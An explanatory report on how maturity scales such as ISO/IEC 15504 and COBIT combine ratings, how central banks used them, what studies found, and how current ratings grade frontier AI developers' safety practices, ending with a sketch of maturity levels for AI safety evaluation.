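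The 2.5 doesn't show which levels the strengths and weaknesses are at. ISO/IEC (2015), in a separate standard on designing measurement frameworks, distinguish compensatory methods of combining scores, in which a good score can make up for a bad one, from non-compensatory methods. JRC's *Step 6* (2018), a set of slides on aggregation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the arithmetic mean as the simplest and most widespread method, and one that allows "perfect substitutability" between good and bad performance. The 15504 rule is non-compensatory between levels, because nothing at level 4 can make up for a gap at level 2. Within a single attribute it usually allows compensation, as when three Fs made up for two Ps in Walker and colleagues' rating for tools.

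The weighted average has a worse problem when applied to requirements. If the company improves its level 1 figure from 95% to 100%, the result falls slightly, from 2.52 to 2.50. If the process stops achieving its purpose altogether and the level 1 figure drops to 0%, the result rises to 7.50 ÷ 2.40, or about 3.1. A process scores 3 whether it meets every requirement at every level in full (15 ÷ 5) or meets each one to 10% (1.5 ÷ 0.5).

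Pederiva's formula avoids this problem when the levels are written as well-separated descriptions. A process at level 5 does not fit the description of level 1, so only the level 5 statements count and the score is close to 5. If the levels are written as requirements, the same process also meets those of level 1, which lowers its score. An assessor who wanted a continuous score could add up the five proportions without normalising them, which gives 3.35 out of 5 in this example. Better work would then never lower the score, but the good measurement would still make up for the gaps in the procedure.

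### The effect of cut-offs

Under the 15504 rule, a difference of one percentage point can change a process's rating by several levels. A process that scores 86% on the requirements of each level from 1 to 4 and 51% on those of level 5 gets four Fs and an L, which puts it at level 5. A second process scores 85% on the requirements of level 1 and 100% on all the others. Almost anyone would prefer it to the first, but it stays at level 1 because an L at that level blocks every higher one.

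This example is extreme, but an assessor who hesitates between "some weaknesses" and "no significant weaknesses" may be choosing between levels that are far apart. ISO/IEC allow assessors to split L into L− (up to 67.5%) and L+ (above that). In the worked example, the 80% would be L+ and the 60% L−. Readers can then see which gaps are nearly closed, but both ratings still count as L when the level is worked out.

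El-Emam and Jung recommend a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the uncertain ratings and recalculating the level. They were mainly concerned about confusion between L and P, but the check works for any boundary between ratings. The ratings in the worked example are F, L, L, F and N. Lowering the level 1 rating to L, or the level 2 rating to P, brings the process down to level 1. Raising the level 2 rating to F brings it up to level 3. No other one-step change affects the result. The assessor should therefore report level 2, with a range of 1 to 3 if unsure about those ratings.

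The same check gives a different result for Walker and colleagues' sample. Changing one rating by one step never raises it above level 3, but any one of three such changes lowers it to level 2: an L for process performance, a P for policies, or a P for skills. So two processes at the same level can differ in how much that level depends on one close judgement.

COBIT 2019 leaves more of these choices to the user. ISACA describes three ways to score activities: the four ratings from F to N, a pass or fail, and a value from 1 to 5. It describes the numerical values as subjective ratings that assessors give after interviews and document reviews. A pass or fail is simpler, but all the uncertainty is about one boundary, and a company that narrowly fails looks the same as one that did nothing. In a separate article on building a maturity model, ISACA advises organisations to write down the evidence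 they would expect for each activity at each level. That would help with any of the three methods, because assessors could compare the evidence with something more specific than a general description.

### Combining releases and processes

A similar problem comes up when an assessor combines several instances of one process. Suppose a company tests its models before each release and an assessor looks at ten releases. The testing process achieved 96% of its outcomes in nine of them and none in the tenth, because the company skipped the tests. The average is 86.4%, so the process is rated F, meaning it fully achieves its purpose, even though the company released one model in ten without any tests. If the assessor used the lowest result instead, the rating would be N and the process would be at level 0.

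Neither averaging nor giving a 0 for any lapse is right for every process. A company that misses one weekly status report in ten is probably managing well enough, and a level of 0 would be absurd. With tests for dangerous capabilities, a release the company was too rushed to test may be the one that matters most, and an average would hide it. Reporting the number of skipped releases next to the rating would avoid most of this difficulty.

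Combining the levels of different processes into one grade for a whole organisation raises the same choice. ISO/IEC (2008) has separate rules for deriving an organisation's maturity level from the capability levels of its processes, and COBIT 2019 in effect takes the lowest level in each focus area. Suppose one company has six processes at level 4 and one at level 1, while another has all seven at level 2. The second company is ahead if the grade is the lowest level, at 2 against 1, but the first is well ahead if the grade is the average, at about 3.6 against 2. There is also the objection that levels are only ranks and so shouldn't be averaged.

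Both methods also depend on which processes the assessment includes. A company can raise its average by adding processes it runs well. This can't raise its lowest level, but leaving out its worst process can. Whoever commissions the assessment therefore needs to settle the list of processes before anyone knows the ratings.

The profile avoids many of these problems. ISO/IEC treat it as the result of an assessment, and the level as something an assessor can derive from it. If a company publishes both, a reader who disagrees with the rule used to derive the level can apply a different one to the profile.

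## What happened when regulators and companies used such scales?

Two central banks have used scales much like COBIT's on the institutions they supervise, and the Dutch one has published results from up to five rounds of examinations. Researchers have also compared COBIT and CMM levels with business results and software defects. The graded practices usually improved. The best evidence that failures became rarer comes from software, where people could count them.

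### What the two supervisors ask for

Saudi Arabia's central bank, SAMA, requires an institution to have a policy, standards and procedures to reach level 3. The board must endorse the policy, which explains why IT matters to the institution and which information it has to protect. The standards specify the controls the institution needs, such as separating duties, and the procedures give staff step-by-step instructions. The institution also has to monitor whether staff follow these documents. COBIT 4.1 included such monitoring only at level 4.

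At SAMA's level 4, an institution must measure whether its controls work, using key risk indicators that each have a threshold for acceptable results. For example, a bank might count the user accounts that stay open after their owners have left and decide how many would mean the control is failing. Level 5 adds automated real-time monitoring and comparison with the rest of the sector.

Under SAMA's cumulative rule, a bank with excellent risk indicators but no board-approved policy stays below level 3.

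De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, asks one level earlier for proof that a control works. Its *Good Practice Information Security 2023* covers 58 controls for pension funds and insurers, from physical access to buildings to the testing of software changes. For 55 of them, DNB expects at least level 3, meaning the institution has tested the control and can show that it operated effectively for at least six months. A control with only four months of evidence is at level 2, even if it works well.

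In auditing, "operated effectively" usually means only that a control ran as designed throughout a period. An insurer can show that a manager reviewed every request for access to its systems without showing that the reviews ever kept an intruder out.

The other three controls make up the risk management cycle: the framework for managing risk, the risk assessment and the plan for acting on it. Institutions are expected to reach level 4 on these. DNB's *Information Security Monitor* (2021) explains that institutions choose and adjust their other controls based on their risk analysis. If the analysis overlooks a threat, an institution may still be exposed even if it runs the remaining 55 controls perfectly.

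| Level | SAMA | DNB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No control, documentation or awareness | Nobody has paid attention to the control |
| 1 | Partly defined control, carried out inconsistently | Partly defined control that depends heavily on individuals |
| 2 | Standard practice, but unwritten | Consistent but informal practice, with less than six months of proof |
| 3 | Approved and documented control, with compliance monitored | Documented control, with at least six months of proof that it works |
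| 4 | Regular measurement of whether the control works | The institution also evaluates, at least yearly, how its controls work together |
| 5 | Continuous improvement, using data from the sector | The institution also prepares for future risks and compares itself with its peers |

DNB based its earlier definitions, in use from 2014, on COBIT 4.1. Its current definitions are explicitly cumulative only from level 3 upwards. Level 4 requires everything in level 3 plus further criteria, and level 5 builds on level 4 in the same way. Levels 0 to 2 still describe weaknesses, but these do not carry over to higher levels, which avoids the contradiction in SAMA's rule.

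DNB's *Benchmarkbrief informatiebeveiliging 2022* (2023), a letter to the pension sector, describes how an examination works. The institution grades itself and submits a file of evidence. Examiners review the documents, then visit to interview staff and check samples. They also consider an opinion from the institution's internal audit function or an outside IT auditor before deciding the levels. An institution that cannot show adequate control of its risks must write an improvement plan.

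### Why the Dutch results rose

DNB reports the share of controls that reach their expected level, rather than a single level for each institution. It reported a share of 64% at the first examination, then 82%, 86%, 88% and 91% at the next four. On a list of 58 controls, the number falling short would have dropped from about 21 to about 5. The examinations go back to 2010, according to the Dutch edition of DNB's *IB Monitor 2021* (2021).

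The obvious explanation for the rises is that security improved. The bank found that being examined for the first time often prompts an institution to start improving its security systematically, and the largest rise, 18 percentage points, came right after the first examination.

Better record-keeping would produce the same pattern, though. The bank counts controls that *demonstrably* work. A pension fund may have tested its backups for years without writing down the results. If it starts keeping records after the first examination, the control can move from level 2 to level 3 even though the backups are no safer. DNB observed that after several examinations, institutions often shift from introducing security standards to maintaining them and demonstrating more efficiently that they work. Records are useful, since managers without them may not notice that a test never took place. But some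 of the rise probably reflects better proof of what institutions were already doing.

The averages also depend on which institutions the bank examines. Each year it selects some for a first examination and others for a follow-up, so the institutions with a fifth examination are not the same group as those with a first. Suppose eight funds have 60% of their controls at the expected level and two large funds have 80%. The average is 64%. If the examiners return only to the two large funds, the next average is 80%, even if no fund has changed its controls. Later averages could also be biased downward if the examiners mostly return to institutions that did badly. The published averages do not follow a fixed group of institutions, so they cannot show how large this effect is.

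Break-ins would be a more direct test of security. DNB reported that about 5% of Dutch insurers and pension institutions had an intruder in their internal systems in 2022, nearly the same as in 2021. Because DNB also saw the threat growing, the steady rate could mean that security improved, but it could equally mean that security stayed the same. More than a quarter of institutions were less capable of collecting and analysing the logs used to detect break-ins. An institution that improves its logging may therefore report more break-ins.

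Other measures did not always improve when maturity levels did. European Pensions' *‘Insufficient improvement’ of cyber resilience in Dutch pension sector* covered the bank's 2023 analysis. Over a year, the share of pension institutions that could not sufficiently demonstrate a mature risk assessment fell from 32% to 21%, and the share that could not do so for the IT risk management framework fell from 34% to 20%. But the average time to install a critical security patch rose from 3.3 to 3.5 days. The increase is small, but attackers can exploit every day of delay.

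The TIBER programme revealed a different kind of weakness by having testers attack institutions' live systems, using current information about real attackers. Many institutions had mainly prepared for criminals who wanted money. Attackers may also want to spy or cause disruption, and they regularly pursued targets that the institution had not identified. DNB calls this "internal tunnel vision". An institution could review a risk assessment with this flaw on schedule every year, and document each review fully, without noticing what was missing.

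Level 4 should make this less likely, because it requires the institution to ask whether its risk management still suits current threats. But over 40% of the institutions examined had not reached level 4 for the risk management cycle, and some had never evaluated the cycle at all. In the pension sector, the most common shortfall was in penetration testing and ethical hacking, the control that most directly tests whether the others would stop an attacker. There, 56% of institutions could not adequately demonstrate it. Among insurers, the most common shortfall was in maintaining applications over their life cycle, at 52%, according to DNB's *Benchmark informatiebeveiliging 2022* (2023).

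The latest results for pension funds are mixed. The consultant Roozenburg summarised them in January 2026 in *IT risk control is pretty good, but not good enough*. In DNB's survey, 20% of respondents said their information security risk management needed further improvement, and not all could show that managing IT risks had improved their control of them. About 14% depended on systems that suppliers no longer supported, down from 23% in DNB's figures for 2022. But 14% needed more than ten days to install critical patches, whereas in 2022 almost 5% took more than ten days on average. These comparisons are rough because the two surveys may have asked different questions or reached different institutions.

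Roozenburg thinks most funds are doing fairly well but still takes the bank's warning seriously, because many funds use the same suppliers. A single supplier that is slow to install patches could expose all of its customers, and a sector average would hardly show it.

### Whether higher levels went with better results

Debreceny and Gray (2013), in *IT Governance and Process Maturity*, studied COBIT's 34 processes at about 50 organisations in several countries, mainly by interviewing the people who ran the processes. Average levels were modest, mostly between 2 and 3, and day-to-day operations tended to score higher than planning and oversight. The study shows that assessors can apply one scale to very different organisations and find differences between processes, but it was not designed to test whether a higher level prevents failures.

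In *The Effect of IT Governance Maturity on IT Governance Performance*, Simonsson, Johnson and Ekstedt (2010) tested more directly whether higher maturity goes with better results. They compared the maturity of IT processes at 35 organisations with senior managers' ratings of how well IT governance served the business, for example by keeping costs down. Organisations with higher maturity generally had better ratings. The relationship was strong for defining the IT organisation, managing quality and allocating costs, and weak for managing projects.

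The overall relationship is more believable than the differences between processes, because with 34 processes and only 35 organisations, some correlations will look strong or weak by chance. Good management may also produce both mature processes and satisfied managers, without one causing the other.

Marrone and colleagues (2010), in *IT Executives' Perception of CobiT*, surveyed IT executives and found that those whose companies had adopted more of COBIT reported more benefits and a better fit between IT and the business. This is useful evidence about satisfaction but weak evidence about performance, because the same executives reported both the adoption and the benefits, and someone who has spent years introducing a framework has reasons to believe that it worked.

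Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 software products from one large IT company. They found that products built at higher CMM levels had fewer defects in testing, relative to the amount of code. Working at a higher level took extra effort, but the company saved more effort by having fewer defects to fix, so it finished products sooner and with less work overall.

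They estimated that a 1% rise in maturity went with a rise of about 1.6% in quality. The direction of this result is more informative than its size, because a 1% rise has no clear meaning on a scale that only ranks levels. Studying one company removes many differences between firms that could distort the comparison. However, a company that moves up the levels over several years may also acquire better tools and more experienced staff, and it is hard to separate their effects completely from those of maturity. The results also come from a company that took process improvement seriously, and may not apply to one that wanted a level only to win a contract.

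### The objections from software developers

US government agencies used maturity levels when choosing software contractors, so a company's grade could affect whether it won a contract. In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) considered the CMM's predecessor too unreliable for this purpose. It graded companies on about a hundred yes-or-no questions, and a few unfavourable answers could keep a company at level 1. Companies with very different abilities therefore got the same grade.

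Humphrey and Curtis replied in the same journal that the questionnaire was only a starting point. Trained evaluators then interviewed staff, examined documents and used their own judgement to interpret the answers. This is a good reply to the complaint about yes-or-no questions. But relying on their judgement makes the result depend more on the evaluators, and later assessors using a draft of ISO/IEC 15504 often had difficulty choosing between neighbouring ratings.

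Bach (1994), a software tester who had worked at Apple, attacked the model more broadly in *The Immaturity of the CMM*. He argued that it had no tested theory behind it, paid too little attention to talented people and encouraged companies to pursue a level for its own sake. A manager aiming for level 3 might find it easier to produce the expected documents than to improve the software. Bach also pointed out that several highly successful makers of commercial software would probably have been at level 1.

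The CMM's developers had already accepted part of this criticism. Paulk and colleagues wrote in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (1993) that the model left out some things a successful project needs, including knowledge of a particular field and ways to hire and keep capable people. Curtis and others later developed a separate maturity model for managing staff.

They also argued that a good company at level 1, like the hypothetical company A, depends on particular people and may not be able to repeat its success without them. This explanation is reasonable, because a level is meant to predict future work and a hit product is evidence about past work. Bach's examples are also a biased sample, since people remember the level 1 companies that succeeded and forget those that went bankrupt. But the explanation needs to be testable. If it is right, level 1 companies should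 do worse over several projects, especially when key staff leave, and a few famous successes cannot settle whether they do.

The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer. Interviews and samples can expose a procedure that exists only on paper, but they are less useful for detecting one that staff follow faithfully to little effect. Harter and colleagues could address this because they had defect counts that did not depend on the assessors' opinion of the process.

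### Where the levels were useful

Maturity levels seem to work best for tasks that change slowly. A pension fund installs patches and restores backups in much the same way every year, so six months of evidence is a reasonable guide to the next six. A company that redesigned a control every three months would never collect enough evidence for the Dutch level 3, even if each version was better than the last.

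Having many similar organisations also helps. DNB can apply the same 58 controls to a whole sector, and it sends the averages to institutions it did not examine that year. A fund's managers may not know how good level 3 is in absolute terms, but if most other funds have reached it for a particular control, they have a reason to ask why theirs has not. An average would be much less informative for a handful of companies with very different businesses.

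Inspection powers matter because companies have a reason to exaggerate when a grade affects their business. The Dutch examiners can check a self-assessment against interviews and samples, and can demand an improvement plan when the evidence falls short. Companies still have an incentive to produce documents for the examiner, but inspection makes it riskier to claim a control that doesn't exist.

Frequent, visible failures are probably the most valuable condition, because they let people check whether higher levels go with fewer failures. Testers find many defects in a large software product, but a break-in at any one pension fund is rare. If 5% of institutions at a low level had a break-in each year, and a higher level halved the rate, a group of 20 institutions would go from an average of one break-in a year to one every two years, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck.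 By the usual statistical standards, detecting it from one year of data would take about 900 institutions in each group.

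## How are AI developers graded now?

There are too few frontier AI developers to run a comparison like that. The four main ratings of AI companies each cover between nine and sixteen, and are based mostly on what the companies publish. All four add up or average separate scores, so a company can make up for a practice it lacks with others it does well. None of them is a cumulative maturity scale, which is meant to prevent this.

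All four of them grade companies, but the new safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) grades models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the four and is updated twice a year. The summer edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The risk assessment domain is the closest to what a maturity grade for safety evaluation would cover. Its indicators include whether a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly it describes its elicitation, whether it runs controlled trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, and whether outside experts check its evaluations.

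The institute's staff collect evidence for each indicator from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for each domain, although not every expert grades every domain. Each expert decides how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the domain scores.

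An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a B− 2.7 and an F 0. A company gets the highest grade whose value its score reaches. Anthropic came first with 2.66, just short of a B−, so it got a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, Meta (1.32) got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) got a D−. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) got an F.

A panel can judge quality. An expert may recognise that a test for biological weapons risk is only a token effort, even though it would earn full credit on a checklist. But readers cannot see how the panel got from the evidence to the grade, because the institute publishes the evidence and keeps the individual grades confidential. A C might mean that the experts agreed, or that half of them gave a B and half a D.

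Some indicators also have little to do with how a company runs its safety work. Under information sharing, the experts consider whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### Percentages from published frameworks

The closest precedent for a COBIT-style grade comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of its 2024 ratings, describes a scale of risk management maturity from 0 (non-existent) to 5 (strong). Chow (2024) reported the results for six companies in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic got the highest score, 2.2, and xAI got 0.

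The scores look like COBIT's, but a 2.2 suggests an average over several scales, whereas a company either reaches a COBIT level or misses it. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that xAI scored 0 because it had published barely anything about risk management. A COBIT score of 0 would instead mean that xAI had no process at all, which outsiders could not have known.

SaferAI left internal governance out of the 2024 ratings. It reasoned that governance affects everything else a company does about risk, so scoring it separately might count the same strength twice. COBIT does nearly the opposite, since its levels mainly describe upstream matters such as responsibility, policies and skills.

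SaferAI has since added governance and switched to percentages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it could not be improved. Four other scores are possible between 0% and 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The report gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can find the exact judgement they disagree with.

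The criteria have different weights and fall into four dimensions that count equally: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company whose framework matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. None of the frameworks earns the remaining 46%, partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding.

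SaferAI discloses that it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. This help may have improved the framework, but it may also have tailored the text to SaferAI's criteria.

These scores are based on what companies promise to do, and companies can break their promises. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also cover only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company can get credit for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

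*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published in 2024 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is an earlier proposal for grading the same documents. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. The paper does not apply the rubric to any company.

### Points for yes-or-no indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. It uses 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. A developer earns one point for disclosing how much water the final training run consumed, and another for evaluating the model's risks before release and publishing the results when the model is released, whatever those results are.

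Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports for the index. The researchers searched for the information on the other six, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into being graded.

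The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since rewritten many of the indicators, so the two figures are hard to compare. Some of the fall is real, because several companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the energy used to train its models in 2024 but not in 2025.

The fourth rating covers the conduct that companies disclose. Starting in 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models, watermarking AI-generated content and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score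 was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Yes-or-no questions still require judgement. Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on about 76% of them, whereas two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, one of which is simply to protect children.

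A yes can also mean that the question did not apply. Eight of the companies made no audio or visual models to watermark but still received all four watermarking points. Those points are worth 13% of the total, as much as Apple's entire score.

### How far the ratings agree

Seven of the companies show how the four ratings compare. A dash means that the rating did not cover the company.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
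| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | Middle group | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | Middle group | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | C | 20% | Middle group | 77% |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | Middle group | 67% |
| Amazon | – | 18% | Middle group | 67% |
| xAI | F | 16% | 14 out of 100 | – |
| IBM | – | – | 95 out of 100 | 53% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead three of the four ratings. IBM is far ahead on transparency but only average on the White House commitments, although the evidence for those two ratings comes from different years. Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind on frameworks but well behind it in the Future of Life Institute's index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks, while Google DeepMind's has more discretionary wording. Other ratings are also based on research and system cards. Both rankings of Meta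 and Google DeepMind can be right, since a company may write a better policy than its competitor but do less in practice.

The ratings are not fully independent of each other either. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though the institute's own panel does the grading.

### What a good average can hide

xAI and Nvidia both get 16% overall in the framework scores, but their scores on individual dimensions differ. Nvidia's four dimension scores range from 11% to 23%. xAI gets over 20% for identifying and analysing risks but only 5% for risk treatment, which covers the safeguards meant to reduce those risks.

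In the White House study, Meta scored 67% overall and nothing for protecting model weights. Ten other companies also got nothing for that commitment.

An average can also stay almost the same while the grades behind it change. Anthropic scored 2.67 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and 2.66 in summer 2026. But its grade for risk assessment, which covers how it tests its models, fell from B to C+, and its grade for information sharing fell from A− to B+, while the other four domains each rose by one step. The expert panel had gained a member and the current harms domain had two new indicators, which may explain some of the movement.

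Z.ai ranks above xAI in the same index despite lower grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. Most of its lead comes from the current harms domain, where it got a C− and xAI got an F. That domain includes model performance on safety benchmarks, so Z.ai's better-behaved models made up for its weaker testing.

SaferAI considers risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept, central to risk management, and wants companies to derive their capability thresholds and safeguards from it. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces the weights SaferAI used that year to average its scores. Defining a risk tolerance makes up 80% of a group of criteria, the group makes up 35% of its dimension, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total. Since 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.07, a company that never defines one could in principle still score 93%.

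### What a cumulative rule would change

Under a cumulative rule, the effect of a missing practice depends on which level requires it. If level 2 required a risk tolerance, a company without one would stay at level 1, however good its safeguards were. If only level 5 required it, lacking one would affect the grade only of a company that had already met every requirement up to level 4.

A simpler way to stop high grades from offsetting low ones is to take a company's lowest grade, as COBIT 2019 does when it combines processes. Applied to the Future of Life Institute's six domains, this would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Each of these would be the company's grade for existential safety, which covers plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Meta, which passed the other five domains, would get the same grade as Mistral, which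 failed five of the six. A cumulative scale could avoid this by reserving the practices that hardly any company has for its higher levels, but its designers would have to justify the order of the practices, which an average doesn't require.

Adding up points and assigning a cumulative level give the same result unless a company has a harder practice without an easier one. For example, SaferAI has separate criteria for whether a company defines its risk tolerance in words, partly in numbers and fully in numbers, and each counts for a third. A company that meets the hardest criterion will normally meet the easier ones, so if each were scored yes or no, the number of criteria met would be the company's level.

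The choice of rule also matters little when one company does nearly everything that another does and more. In the Transparency Index, Anthropic satisfied several indicators that OpenAI did not, and missed only two that OpenAI satisfied: a bug bounty and a policy on keeping and deleting data. A cumulative rule could put OpenAI ahead only if it required either of those at a low level.

A badly chosen requirement does much more damage on a cumulative scale than in a percentage score. Meta was releasing the weights of its flagship model to the public at the time of the White House study, so it had less reason to keep them secret. The study's three indicators on protecting weights lowered Meta's score by at most 10 percentage points. If protecting weights were a requirement for level 2, Meta could not get past level 1. A cumulative scale therefore needs clear rules for requirements that do not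 apply, and for companies that achieve the same aim in another way. SaferAI already allows for alternatives on some criteria by counting only the better of two approaches.

### Maturity models for organisations that use AI

Most existing maturity models for AI are designed for organisations that adopt AI, not those that train frontier models. ISACA has published guidance on applying COBIT to AI, and CMMI AIM (2026) extends the CMMI family of maturity models to AI. A typical user would be something like a bank that buys a model and has to decide who may use it, on which data, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

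*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a maturity model based on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI. Dotan and colleagues are concerned with the harm AI can do to people and society. They address private companies in general, which they consider far behind the emerging consensus on good practice.

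Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) defines 24 dimensions of maturity, based on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 specialists and practitioners. Organisations use them to assess themselves, as managers did with COBIT, so the model does not need to produce a ranking that outsiders can trust.

A frontier developer could borrow from all of these for general matters such as who is responsible for AI risk. But a scale written for banks, hospitals and retailers is unlikely to explain in detail how to elicit a model's full abilities or run a laboratory trial with novices, because hardly any of its users will ever do either. Anyone who wants to grade frontier developers by maturity would have to write the requirements for such work.

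### The ratings side by side

COBIT 5 is in the last row for comparison.

| Rating | What it grades | Evidence | How the scores combine | Cumulative levels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices and model behaviour in six domains | Public documents, news reports, benchmarks and a company survey | Average of the experts' grades, then of the domains | No |
| Stelling and colleagues | Published safety frameworks | The text of the frameworks | Weighted average of 65 criteria | No |
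| Wan and colleagues | What companies disclose | Companies' transparency reports and public information | Number of indicators met, out of 100 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Disclosed conduct on eight commitments | Companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | Share of 30 indicators met | No |
| COBIT 5 | How well an organisation runs one process | Internal documents and interviews | Highest level largely achieved, with all lower levels fully achieved | Yes |

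## What would the levels require of AI evaluation and documentation?

Regulators and evaluators have already set out much of what they expect, so the requirements could build on that work. The most detailed source is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The drafters assumed that this chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

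METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, based mainly on the Code, that shows how a developer might word its own commitments. Neither document has maturity levels. A company that signs the Code accepts all of its requirements at once, so a signatory at level 2 of a maturity scale would probably be breaking some of them. The two ladders below illustrate one way to sort the requirements into levels. They are not an established standard, and safety practices may not build on one another in this order.

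### Five levels for safety evaluation

| Level | Requirement | Evidence an assessor could look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Performed | Before every release, the developer tests the model for each severe risk on a fixed list, and whoever decides on the release receives a finding for each | Dated results, thresholds and release decisions |
| 2, Managed | Named people are responsible for the tests and have the staff, time, computing power and access they need | Plans, budgets, staff lists and calendars |
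| 3, Standardised | Staff follow one written protocol at every release and record any departure from it | The protocol, the settings of each test and a list of exceptions |
| 4, Measured | The developer measures how far its tests understate the model's abilities, how much the results vary and how often they are wrong | Repeated tests, elicitation comparisons and error counts |
| 5, Improved | The developer finds the causes of measured failures, changes its tests and checks whether the change worked | Failure records and before-and-after comparisons |

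Level 1 depends on a fixed list of risks, because otherwise a company could test only for those it expects to handle well. The Code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A test must also produce a real finding, so it should not count if the model refused most of the questions and nobody checked whether it could have answered them.

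Level 1 does not require the most demanding tests available. The Frontier Model Forum considers that comparing a model well behind the frontier with an older model is usually enough.

For level 2, the Code divides responsibility for risk into four roles. A board committee or independent body oversees the work. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says this is the part of the Code's rules on responsibility that most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for it.

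Making someone responsible for evaluation is of little use unless they have the resources to do it. Under METR's template, the developer promises evaluators enough computing power for long tests, engineers to help fix problems, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The developer also tells them whether anyone spent at least one full-time week drawing out the model's abilities on complex tasks. An assessor can check all of these, but it is much harder to check whether a developer gave its evaluators "adequate" resources unless it wrote down beforehand what they would need.

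A written protocol at level 3 would mainly make scores comparable between models. The Frontier Model Forum recommends consistent prompting, because a new model that scores lower than an old one may only have received worse instructions. But a protocol that never changed would soon be out of date, and the Code expects signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods. The protocol could therefore allow staff to adopt a better method as long as they also retest an older model with it, to learn how much of any change in the score came from the method.

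### Measuring how good the tests are

Level 4 is the first level that a company cannot meet just by being well organised. The Code expects evaluations to have three properties, each of which developers can partly measure: internal validity (the results are accurate in the test setting), external validity (the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducibility.

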